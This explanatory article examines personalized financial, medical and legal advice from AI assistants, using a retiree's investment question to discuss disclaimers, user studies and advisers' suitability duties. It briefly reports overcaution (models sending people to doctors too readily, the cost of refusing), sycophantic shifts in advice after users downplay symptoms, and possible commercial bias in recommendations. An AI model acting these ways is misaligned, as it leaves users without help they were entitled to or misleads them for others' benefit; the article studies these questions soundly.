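# Personalized financial, medical and legal advice from AI assistants, and what disclaimers can do

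## What counts as personalized advice, and what a disclaimer is for

AI assistants are general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions in conversation. People often ask them for help with their own savings, symptoms and legal disputes. People who give such help for a living often need a license or owe legal duties to their clients. AI assistants have no license, and their answers often come with a disclaimer, which is a statement that limits what the answer counts as, how far the reader can trust it, or who is responsible for it.

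*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June, found that 34 percent use chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organization, put monthly use at 29 percent, up from about 17 percent two years earlier.

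The figures for money are lower and depend on what the survey asked. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, a Gallup report, found that 18 percent of US adults who had looked for financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. About three-quarters of adults had looked for guidance, so roughly one adult in seven had used AI for it. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) found that 25 percent of adults had used AI for their finances, including people who only researched a topic or a company. Nine percent had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what they learned, and 5 percent had made a specific investment. The last figure is rough because it represents about fifty people in a sample of 1,000.

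### One question, three answers

Maria is 58, has $120,000 in savings and will retire in four years. She asks an assistant whether to put all of it in a share fund, which pools many people's money to buy company shares.

The assistant might explain how such a fund works and add that share funds have tended to grow faster than bond funds over long periods but fall further in bad years. This is general information, meaning facts or explanations that do not suggest what a particular person should do.

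An assistant might instead reply that money someone will need within five years is generally better in bonds or cash than in shares. This is a recommendation, but about types of investment rather than a particular one. Financial regulators call this generic advice.

Or it might reply: "You retire in four years, so don't put it all in shares. Keep $80,000 in a savings account and put $40,000 into Fund X." This is personalized advice. It suggests a course of action that rests on one person's circumstances, or that the adviser presents as right for that person. (The amounts are only for illustration.)

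Suppose the assistant gives the same reply but leaves out the name of the fund. Most people would still call it personalized, since it uses Maria's age and plans to tell her what she should do. European investment law uses a narrower term, "personal recommendation", which has to concern a particular financial product. ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023), a guide by the EU's financial markets regulator to the EU's main investment law, gives "bonds rather than shares" as an example of generic advice, and treats advice on which asset class would be better for an investor as normally generic too. The advice is no longer generic once the firm also names a product. *PERG 8.26 The investment must be a particular investment*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), takes the same approach. Advice to invest in Japan rather than Europe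 is generic until the adviser names a particular Japanese share, and then all of the advice becomes part of a regulated activity.

For Maria this is an odd place to draw the line. If shares fall by 40 percent, she loses $48,000 with all her money in the fund and $16,000 with a third of it there. The choice between one broad share fund and another will rarely matter as much, yet advice on that choice triggers the stricter rules. ESMA warns that a firm still probably breaches its duty to act honestly and fairly in a client's interests if it presents generic advice as suitable for the client when it is not, but that duty applies to investment firms.

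The line between information and advice is also unclear, because an adviser can recommend something without writing "you should". ESMA gives the example of a firm that shows a client several products and highlights one with the phrase "people like you tend to buy this product". The phrase may be true, but it is still an implicit recommendation.

Maria's question also arises in medicine and law. Suppose a man's new blood-pressure tablets make him dizzy, and he asks whether to stop taking them. Telling him that dizziness is a known side effect of such drugs is information. Telling him that people should not stop them suddenly without speaking to the prescriber is generic advice. "Take half a tablet from tonight" is personalized advice, and so is "that sounds harmless, carry on", although it recommends no treatment. LSU Law Center's *Exercising Independent Medical Judgment* explains that a physician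 can exercise medical judgment on a patient's behalf by implying that no treatment is necessary, and that the key legal question is whether the patient reasonably relied on that judgment.

American court clerks see tenants with eviction notices every day and must help them without taking sides. *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* (2022), an essay in the journal *Judicature*, defines legal information as facts about the law and the legal process, and legal advice as guidance on what a particular client should do to serve their interests. The Indiana courts' *How court staff can and cannot assist with your case* offers a rule of thumb: staff may answer questions that begin with "who", "what", "when", "where" or "how", but not "should" or "whether". So a clerk can tell a tenant how to file an answer to the notice but not whether to fight it.

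The rule is useful at a counter, but it depends on how a question is worded, and people don't word their questions to suit it. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, gives "Can my landlord evict me for this?" as a typical request for advice on one's rights and options. The question contains neither forbidden word, yet nobody can answer it without applying the law to this tenant's facts. Of 1,367 conversations with legal content, 71 percent sought personalized or practical guidance. The study deliberately gathered legal conversations, so this figure does not measure how many people ask assistants about law. A language model labeled the conversations, and it seems to have done so accurately. In a sample of 200, it found 88 requests for guidance, and two human reviewers, who could see its labels, settled on 84.

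The Illinois courts' *Safe Harbor Guide* provides a better test. Under it, information is the same for everyone who asks, while advice depends on the person and the facts of the case. The test also works for Maria's question. If a 30-year-old with a steady job asked the same thing, the $80,000 and $40,000 figures would need to change, but the explanation of share funds and the remark about money needed within five years would not.

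### What makes a decision high-stakes

Personalized advice can be trivial, as when an assistant picks a film for someone. The stakes depend on how much the person could lose, whether they can undo the decision, how soon they must make it, and whether they can check the answer before acting on it.

How serious a loss is depends on what a person has. If Maria puts everything in the fund and it falls by 40 percent in the first year, she has $72,000 left, and the fund must then grow by about 19 percent a year for three years to recover her loss. A 30-year-old could wait longer for the fund to recover. *WildSEEK* (2026), a set of criteria for scoring assistants' answers, gives gambling and debt as examples of high-stakes financial guidance, presumably because people in those situations have no room for a further loss. It requires no disclaimer for the question "What is a mortgage?". Some evidence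 suggests that people with little room for loss rely on assistants more than others do. Kemp found that, among Americans who had sought guidance, 21 percent of the financially stressed had used AI, against 15 percent of the financially comfortable. The difference in their use of professional advisers was much larger, at 14 percent against 60 percent.

Maria can undo her decision by selling the fund on almost any working day, but selling won't recover any money she has lost. She is under little time pressure and could think for a month before deciding, whereas the tenant may have only days.

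People most easily overlook whether the user can check the answer. Maria can confirm in minutes what a share fund is. To confirm that $40,000 is the right amount for her, she would need the judgment she lacked when she asked. She can't learn much from the result either, because even reckless advice looks wise in a rising market. In a 2024 KFF poll, 56 percent of US adults were not confident they could tell whether what chatbots told them was true, and the question was about information in general, which is easier to check.

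### Four kinds of disclaimer

Suppose the assistant tells Maria to put $40,000 into Fund X, and the answer comes with a disclaimer. The disclaimer could be any of four quite different statements.

"This is not financial advice" and "I'm an AI, not a doctor" deny that an answer has the status of professional advice. "AI can make mistakes" is a warning about accuracy that applies to any answer, including a recipe. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents rated vague wording of this sort poorly and preferred specific encouragement to double-check or verify the result. These are opinions about wording, though, and people may not follow the disclaimers they prefer.

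"Speak to a financial adviser before you decide" is a referral. It doesn't imply that the answer is flawed, and a human doctor might well add something similar to good advice. Terms that limit liability are usually in the contract between the company and the user, separate from the answer. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes Anthropic's terms, under which the company provides its services and their outputs "AS IS" and the customer uses them "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK".

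Estimates of how often assistants give disclaimers depend on whether referrals to a professional are counted. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, put mental-health questions to 41 language models and collected 35,055 replies. By their count, 85 percent recommended a professional, but only 11 percent stated that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified. The 85 percent figure is uncertain because a language model did the counting. In a test sample where it flagged 85 percent of replies as referrals, human coders flagged 74 percent and often disagreed with one another. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap between referrals and disclaimers, so counting referrals as disclaimers would make it seem that most replies have a disclaimer when few do. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025)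 counts only statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" and expressly excludes suggestions to consult a physician.

None of the four has to change the advice itself. *NodeSyn* (2026), a project on test data for AI evaluation, has a category for medical answers that combine a denial with instructions. In its example, an assistant says it is an AI and not a doctor, then gives specific doses of loperamide, a diarrhea drug, and names types of antibiotic.

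### Three jobs

A company may add a disclaimer for any of three reasons. It may hope to change what the user does, so that Maria checks the answer, asks someone else, or invests less. It may hope to change the legal nature of the service, so that what would have been regulated advice is mere information. Or it may hope to shift responsibility for harm, so that if Fund X collapses, Maria bears the loss instead of the company.

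Each requires different evidence. To learn whether a warning changes behavior, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others, and compare what they do. The change may also be for the worse, as it would have been if a warning had scared Maria away from a sound answer. Regulators and courts decide the legal nature of a service, mostly by looking at what the provider did. ESMA considers that if a firm tells a client that a product would suit the client's needs, a disclaimer that this was not advice is unlikely to change the nature of the communication. Responsibility for harm depends on contracts and negligence law, and a court may not decide it until years after the conversation.

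So a disclaimer can do one of these jobs without doing the other two. Suppose Maria reads "speak to a financial adviser", does so, and never buys Fund X. The disclaimer has changed her behavior as intended, but the assistant still made a recommendation, because, as ESMA notes, a recommendation counts as one even if the investor doesn't act on it. Or suppose a court upholds the company's terms and leaves Maria with the whole loss. That wouldn't show that the terms made her more careful, since she may never have opened them.

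Something close to this second case has already happened, though it has not been tested in court. In October 2025 OpenAI reworded its terms to bar the use of its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) read the change as an attempt to move responsibility onto users, and one doubted that it would be enough. OpenAI said that it had not changed how the model behaves, and users could still get a draft contract the day after the change.

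The FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations* considers websites that let customers filter investments, and advises that a "legalistic disclaimer" is unlikely to keep a firm from giving a personal recommendation. The firm should instead explain, prominently and clearly, how limited its service is and that the customer may end up with unsuitable investments. A firm that does this may well avoid giving a personal recommendation, but its customer may still buy the wrong fund.

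Under the same FCA guidance, whether a firm gives a personal recommendation depends partly on whether it leads the customer to think it is giving one. A plain explanation might both correct that impression and make the customer more careful. But the regulator's test is what a customer could reasonably expect, and an experiment that counted how many people changed their minds after a warning would not show that.

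## How an assistant turns personal facts into a recommendation, and where it fails

Maria told the assistant that she is 58, has $120,000 in savings, and will retire in four years. There are five steps from her circumstances to a purchase of Fund X. First, Maria chooses what to mention. Second, the assistant asks for more facts or proceeds without them. Third, it may add facts that it stored in earlier conversations or inferred from what she wrote. Fourth, it forms a recommendation. Fifth, Maria reads it and decides what to do. An error can enter at any step, but most tests of AI advice look only at the fourth.

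### What one missing fact does

Suppose Maria owes $30,000 on credit cards at 22 percent interest and didn't think to mention it. The debt costs her $6,600 a year, and paying it off saves her that sum without any risk. A fund would have to return 22 percent every year to do as well, so she should pay off the cards before she invests.

Suppose instead that she has no debt and that her employer's pension will cover all her living costs. Then she won't need to spend her savings when she retires. She could leave them alone for twenty years, which is probably long enough to recover from a fall of 40 percent, so the main reason to keep most of the money out of shares no longer applies.

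Or suppose Maria's mother is about to move into a care home, which will cost Maria $30,000 a year more than she can pay from her salary. The $80,000 in her savings account will cover this for two years and eight months. After that she will have to sell the fund at whatever price it fetches, so she should not have bought it.

Maria's question doesn't include enough information to distinguish these three situations. An assistant that answers "$80,000 in savings, $40,000 in the fund" without asking for more is assuming that she has no expensive debt, no large pension and nobody to support. Maria can correct these assumptions if the answer lists them; otherwise, the answer looks equally sensible whether or not it fits her. Robo-advisers, regulated services that assign portfolios automatically, ask every customer a fixed set of questions, so they rely less on what the customer thinks to mention.

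### Where people and chatbots lost the facts

The best evidence from real people is a randomized experiment in *Nature Medicine*. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios as if they were the patient. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a level of care on a five-step scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

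Three groups of participants consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. The control group did about equally well on the level of care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models.

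| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model named one when it had the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentioned one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second comes largely from what participants told the chatbot. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which made it hard for the model to suggest anything else.

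The drop from the second row to the third happened when participants read the replies. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 percent of these were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7 percent of those were right. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been almost as accurate.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room.

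The scoring helped the models a little. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had a better chance, and people tend to list fewer conditions. But the question about level of care allowed only one answer, and GPT-4o and Command R+ also did better on it alone than with people. The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more or less fully.

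The more serious objection is that the experiment ran in autumn 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, tested current models on 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the right main diagnosis in about 98 to 99 percent of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in about 98 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon in about 97 percent. Xia rewrote each case in six styles, including anxious, uneducated and very polite ones, and the style made almost no difference.

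But these cases came from complete medical records, so someone had already asked the patient when the symptoms began and which other symptoms were absent. Xia's test skips the two points where Bean's participants went wrong. GPT-4o already scored close to 95 percent when given the full scenario, yet the people who used it did no better than people with a search engine. A rise from 95 to 98 percent on complete records is little evidence that users now do better.

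A company also can't easily find out how well real people will do with an assistant by using a model to simulate patients. Bean and colleagues tried this, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than the real participants. They also did well in different scenarios from the real participants.

Newer evidence about the last step comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for real cases, with and without AI. The physicians wrote better plans when they could consult GPT-5.4, a fairly recent model, but they often left out valuable recommendations it had given them and scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Unlike Bean's participants, they did benefit from the model, probably because they started with the whole case in writing and knew enough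 to recognize a good suggestion.

### Whether assistants ask

Doctors don't expect patients to know which facts matter. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, doctors who had read the referral letter and taken the patient's history reached the finally accepted diagnosis in 66 cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and tests whether chatbots do the same work.

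The researchers wrote four cases that open with realistic messages, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In July 2026 they sent the cases to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three models responded to the sore leg with treatment for a muscle strain. The patient later reported using hormonal contraception and having a swollen calf after a long journey, which together suggest a blood clot. When a patient wrote "chest hurt", all three models instead began with emergency warning signs and questions.

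The same pattern appears in a larger test. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring rules written by physicians. When a question lacked essential facts but sounded harmless, the models still gave specific guidance in 73 percent (GPT-5.4) to 96 percent (DeepSeek R1) of cases. When a question lacked essential facts but sounded urgent, they did so in 5 to 36 percent of cases. Language models did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap this wide is hard to explain as a scoring error.

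Assistants seem to respond more to alarming details than to missing information. If they handle financial questions the same way, they may overlook what is missing from Maria's calm question about a share fund, because nothing in it is alarming.

Better instructions help somewhat. Hua and colleagues told the models to ask a few questions before giving any advice, and the number of runs with home-care advice in the first reply fell from 9 in 12 to none. But the models didn't always ask the right question. One patient who was vomiting had diabetes and had skipped insulin, and only one model in three asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. In Handler's test, a general safety instruction reduced premature answers by only 4 to 8 percentage points. When users had already given enough detail, the models asked for more or referred them elsewhere in 3.5 percent of cases, with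 or without the instruction.

In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians compared replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model for free users, with replies written by other physicians. The physicians failed to ask for needed context more often than the model did. This may be compatible with what Hua and colleagues saw when they typed "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" into ChatGPT with the same model. The reply asked about major medical conditions, but only at the very end, after advice on fluids, bland food and rest. A reviewer who reads the whole reply will give credit for that question, even though a sick person may stop reading before reaching it.

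### Facts the user didn't type

An assistant can fill some gaps from memory. ChatGPT and Claude can both carry information between conversations, so Maria's assistant might know about her credit cards because she complained about them in March.

That only helps if the assistant uses the information correctly. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could piece together facts about invented people that were hidden in records from their phone apps. The cheaper current models scored below 60 percent on following changes over time, spotting broader patterns, and deciding whether a person's constraints ruled out an action. They got fewer than one case in ten right on all three attempts. A model with this weakness might know about Maria's debt but miss that she paid it off in June. She would have trouble noticing the mistake, because the answer might not mention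 the debt.

### The same answer, rated for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether answers that look safe in general look less safe once a reviewer knows who received them. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money that contained no personal details. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients, some secure and some with several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, once without a profile and once with one.

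The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") when they were rated without a client profile. When identical answers were rated with a profile, the rating stayed there or rose for the most secure clients, but fell to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable.

Adding personal facts to the questions narrowed this gap but didn't close it. When the researchers added up to five facts to each question and collected new answers, the rating for the most vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. Poor choice of facts doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. A hundred regular chatbot users per topic ranked the facts they would be likely to mention, and ten professionals ranked the facts that mattered most for safe advice. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts on health and 3.75 on finance.

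Bean's transcripts suggest that what people type differs from what they say they would mention. The rating is an even weaker point. Nobody checked o3's scores against those of human experts, and o3 may score an answer lower because a sick, indebted and lonely client is at greater risk, regardless of the advice. A drop in scores is believable, since Maria's case shows how it can happen, but its size is much less certain.

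### How good the recommendations are

The quality of the recommendation depends heavily on the system and on what the test counts as an error. Wu and colleagues built their test from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Following an AI system's advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. Tools built for clinicians, which look up medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a necessary medical test.

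The results for health products aimed at the public are harder to interpret. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

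Those 64 responses came from only four case descriptions, each of either an asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, meningitis and two other classic emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses.

The test's format also mattered. The original prompt demanded a letter from A to D and allowed no clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six other models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models underrated the urgency 17 percent of the time with the original prompt and 50 percent of the time when they replied in ordinary prose to a patient-style message. All the prose errors were advice to see someone the same day, which the scale rates below an emergency.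 In many replies, the models also told patients to go to hospital if they noticed some further sign. That may be good advice, but it leaves the final judgment to the patient, and Bean's participants were poor at choosing among the possibilities a chatbot gave them.

The 52 percent figure shows that ChatGPT Health can misjudge a condition that is getting worse but doesn't yet look dramatic, not that it misses half of all emergencies. For comparison, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of purpose-built tools, found that they underrated the urgency of 2 to 17 percent of cases. No study in the review reported serious harm caused by the tools.

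GPT-5.4 outscored physicians on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of difficult clinical conversations, about a third of which came from physicians who were trying to make the models fail. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 on its own, and 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and internet access. The 11-point difference between the two GPT-5.4 scores suggests that the product around a model matters a good deal. However, OpenAI wrote the test, and it scores written replies, while doctors usually see patients in person and can ask them questions.

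Financial advice has a similar weakness. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge AI advice about money, cites research in which models' recommendations mostly followed established financial principles but were less reliable on the details of planning for a particular household. This is consistent with Maria's case, since a model can have learned that people should pay off high-interest debt first and still advise her without finding out that she has any.

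None of these scores applies to legal advice. Whether a landlord can evict a tenant depends on the place, the lease and the date on the notice, but a tenant who asks "Can my landlord evict me for this?" has supplied none of those facts. An answer that is correct in one state may be wrong in another.

### The case for tailored advice

An assistant that gives only general information can still mislead people. "Keep money you need within five years out of shares" is a sound rule, but if Maria has a good pension, she might take her retirement date as the date she needs the money and hold cash for decades. If she has credit-card debt, the rule doesn't address that more urgent problem.

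Refusing to answer has a cost as well. Wu and colleagues worked out what would happen if an adviser recommended nothing at all, and this risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases. The worst AI system in their main comparison risked it in 24.6 percent. (Someone whom an assistant turns away may go to a doctor instead, so the comparison is only fair for people who wouldn't.)

Many people have no professional to turn to. Among Americans in the Gallup survey who sought financial guidance, stressed people were far less likely than comfortable ones to have used a professional adviser. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) argues that no existing source of financial advice is at once affordable, widely accessible, personalized and good. Court clerks are not allowed to tell a tenant whether to fight an eviction. A commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, reported in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots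 for Health Advice* (2026), describes the growth of chatbot use as a symptom of poor access to care.

In interviews and surveys for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people typically used AI when care was unavailable or inconvenient, but also when they didn't yet think they needed care. Some of them had access to a doctor and were deciding whether to go.

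The access argument is evidence that people need help, but not that assistants provide it. Someone without a doctor usually has a search engine and a health service's website. In Bean's study, the only large randomized trial of ordinary people described here, the control group had the same resources and did as well as the chatbot users or better. A trial with current models could easily turn out differently. GPT-5.4 did help the participants in Wu's study, but they were physicians.

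Some useful help needs few personal facts. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) describes a chatbot that corrects ten of the most common mistaken beliefs about money, including the belief that past performance predicts future returns. Maria could learn that this is false without revealing her age.

### The case against

The strongest objection concerns omissions, which users can't see. Maria can dispute what the assistant says, but she is unlikely to notice that it never asked about her debts. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople liked all the answers about equally. The groups were tiny, but the result fits with Bean's finding that people could hardly tell a chatbot's good suggestions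 from its bad ones. Tailoring may make this worse, because an answer that mentions Maria's age and retirement date gives the impression that the assistant has considered her whole situation.

Assistants may also tell people what they want to hear. Maria might write, "I'm going to put it all in shares, that's sensible at my age, isn't it?" and get a more favourable answer than the plan deserves. The medical evidence is mixed. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 32 of 240 borderline responses, against 8 of 240 without the remark. An opinion in the question can therefore change the answer, but only about half of all the changes were toward less urgent care, and nearly all of those that followed such a remark stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. In Hua's test, when someone announced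 a dangerous plan, such as drinking alcohol and sleeping off severe stomach pain, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 cases. A risky investment plan is less obviously dangerous, so a model might be less likely to correct it.

A human adviser's bad habit harms only that adviser's clients, but an assistant's error can reach far more people. OpenAI says more than 230 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, so an error that affected one in 10,000 of them would reach more than 23,000 people a week. Asking the same assistant again may not help, because in Ramaswamy's test ChatGPT Health underrated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses. But a company can correct an error for everyone at once, which no profession can do. OpenAI reports that the share of health replies its monitors flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71 percent in two months.

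Commercial bias would be the hardest fault for a user to detect. If a company earns a fee whenever someone buys Fund X, its assistant might recommend the fund slightly too often. Incentives can also make an assistant too cautious. Bean and colleagues point out that developers may prefer models that send people to a doctor too readily, although they found no significant sign of this in their own experiment. Maria sees only one answer, and putting $40,000 in Fund X may be reasonable for her. To detect the bias, she would have to compare thousands of answers to people in her position, which she can't do but the company can.

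## The duty to recommend only what suits the client

Financial advisers have a suitability duty, which requires them to learn a client's circumstances and recommend only what fits them. A licensed adviser who told a client to buy a fund without asking whether she had debts, as an AI assistant can, would probably be breaking the law. The details of the duty differ between countries and kinds of firm, but it has five steps: learning about the client, understanding the product, matching the two, dealing with conflicts of interest and keeping a record.

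### How an adviser would handle Maria's question

The adviser starts with the facts Maria left out. ESMA explains that EU law requires a firm to find out what she knows about investing, what her finances are, how much she could afford to lose, what she wants the money for, how much risk she accepts and whether she has preferences about sustainability. The rule for US brokers, *2111. Suitability*, from their own regulatory body, FINRA, has a similar list that includes her tax status, her other investments and her liquidity needs (how likely she is to need cash quickly). For a full financial plan, the *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) from the SEC, the main US securities regulator, adds debts and insurance.

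These questions should reveal Maria's credit-card debt and her pension. They are less likely to reveal the cost of her mother's care home, because it is a future cost. FINRA doesn't require brokers to ask whether there is anything else they should know, though it considers learning as much as possible about a customer better practice.

FINRA describes risk tolerance as both the ability and the willingness to lose money in exchange for a chance of higher returns. Maria may be willing to lose money, but if she has to pay for a care home, she can't afford to. An adviser who asked only how she feels about risk would miss this.

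If Maria refuses to discuss her debts, a broker may not assume that she has none. The broker can still make a recommendation, but only if other information gives a reasonable basis for thinking that it suits her. The assistant that divided her savings without asking her anything assumed that she had no debts, which a broker may not do.

Next, the adviser has to understand what Fund X holds, what it charges, how far it could fall and how quickly Maria could sell it. A broker who recommends a product without understanding its risks and rewards violates FINRA's rule for that reason alone. The SEC expects advisers to investigate an investment before recommending it, and has taken action against one who recommended offshore funds without investigating them properly. An assistant that relied on a two-year-old description of Fund X could fail at this step even if it knew everything about Maria.

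The adviser must then match the investment to the client. Fund X may be excellent and still be wrong for a woman who pays 22 percent interest on her credit cards. The SEC treats cost as one factor among many, so an adviser who recommends the cheapest fund without considering anything else hasn't met the duty.

Brokers must also consider their recommendations as a series. Suppose a broker advises Maria to move her $40,000 between similar funds six times in a year, and each move costs 1 percent. Each move might look reasonable by itself, but the six together are hard to defend because she pays about $2,400, and her investments must grow by roughly 6 percent before she makes any money.

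The fourth step matters if the adviser's firm earns a commission on Fund X. An investment adviser must either remove such a conflict or disclose it fully enough for Maria to give informed consent. Her consent doesn't make an unsuitable fund suitable, and in the SEC's view, disclosure and consent do not by themselves satisfy the duty to act in a client's best interest. For brokers, Regulation Best Interest (eCFR, *§ 240.15l-1 Regulation best interest*) goes further on some incentives by requiring firms to abolish sales contests, quotas and bonuses for selling particular securities within a limited period.

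Finally, the adviser keeps a record, so someone else can check whether the fund suited Maria on the facts she gave. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019) also requires brokers to keep certain information they collect from customers or give to them. FINRA's rule requires less paperwork, but brokers who decide that a fact about a customer is irrelevant must document why. A chat history preserves what Maria typed and what the assistant replied, but it may not show why the assistant chose $40,000.

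### Who owes the duty, and when

The EU's investment law, MiFID II, has one suitability rule for investment firms. The United States has different rules for brokers, who carry out trades and may recommend them, and for investment advisers, whose business is advice. Advisers have a fiduciary duty, a duty of care and loyalty that requires them to put the client's interests first.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | When it applies | What breaches it |
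|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II | Investment firms, including banks that give investment advice | When the firm makes a personal recommendation to a client or potential client | Recommending a product that doesn't suit the client |
| FINRA Rule 2111 | Brokers, where Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply | When the broker recommends a security or investment strategy to a customer | Recommending without a reasonable basis for thinking that it suits the customer |
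| Regulation Best Interest | Brokers who make recommendations to individuals for personal or household purposes | When the broker makes the recommendation | Putting the broker's interests first, or failing in disclosure, care or the handling of conflicts |
| Fiduciary duty | Investment advisers | Throughout the relationship with the client | Advice that isn't in the client's best interest, or a conflict that the adviser neither removes nor fully discloses |

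Maria is investing her own savings, so her broker would come under Regulation Best Interest, not Rule 2111. The difference between a broker and an adviser would matter most after she bought the fund, for example if she lost her job six months later. The SEC's *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care* confirms that the broker's obligation applies only when the broker makes a recommendation, so the broker would not have to call her. An adviser who charges a yearly percentage of her portfolio to look after it has to keep monitoring it, and would probably have to ask about her finances again after learning of the job loss. An adviser who sold her one plan for a one-time fee probably would not have to.

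American rules are broader than European ones for advice that names no product. In the EU such advice is normally only generic, but FINRA's rule covers a recommended investment strategy even if the broker names no security. The rule exempts general education, such as the past returns of shares and bonds. It also exempts models for dividing money between types of investment, but only if they are based on generally accepted theory, their important assumptions are disclosed and they recommend no particular security. The $80,000 and $40,000 split might qualify for this second exemption if a broker gave it to Maria without naming Fund X and told her it assumed she had no expensive debt and no large pension.

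These duties bind investment firms, brokers and advisers. An AI company does not take them on merely because its assistant talks about money, but only if the assistant's conversations make the company an investment firm, broker or adviser. In the EU, that depends mainly on what counts as investment advice.

### Five tests for investment advice

ESMA's 2023 briefing sets out five tests, and a communication must meet all of them to be investment advice:

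1. It is a recommendation, and not only information.
2. It concerns a transaction in a particular financial product, such as buying, holding or selling a fund.
3. The firm presents it as suitable for the person, or bases it on that person's circumstances.
4. It does not go exclusively to the public.
5. The person receives it as an actual or potential investor, or as an agent for one.

"You retire in four years, so put $40,000 into Fund X" appears to meet them all. It suggests a course of action, names a fund and gives Maria's retirement as the reason. The reply goes only to her, even though anyone can use the assistant. ESMA includes interactive software among the ways a firm can give advice. Maria is a potential investor, and it doesn't matter whether she pays for the answer.

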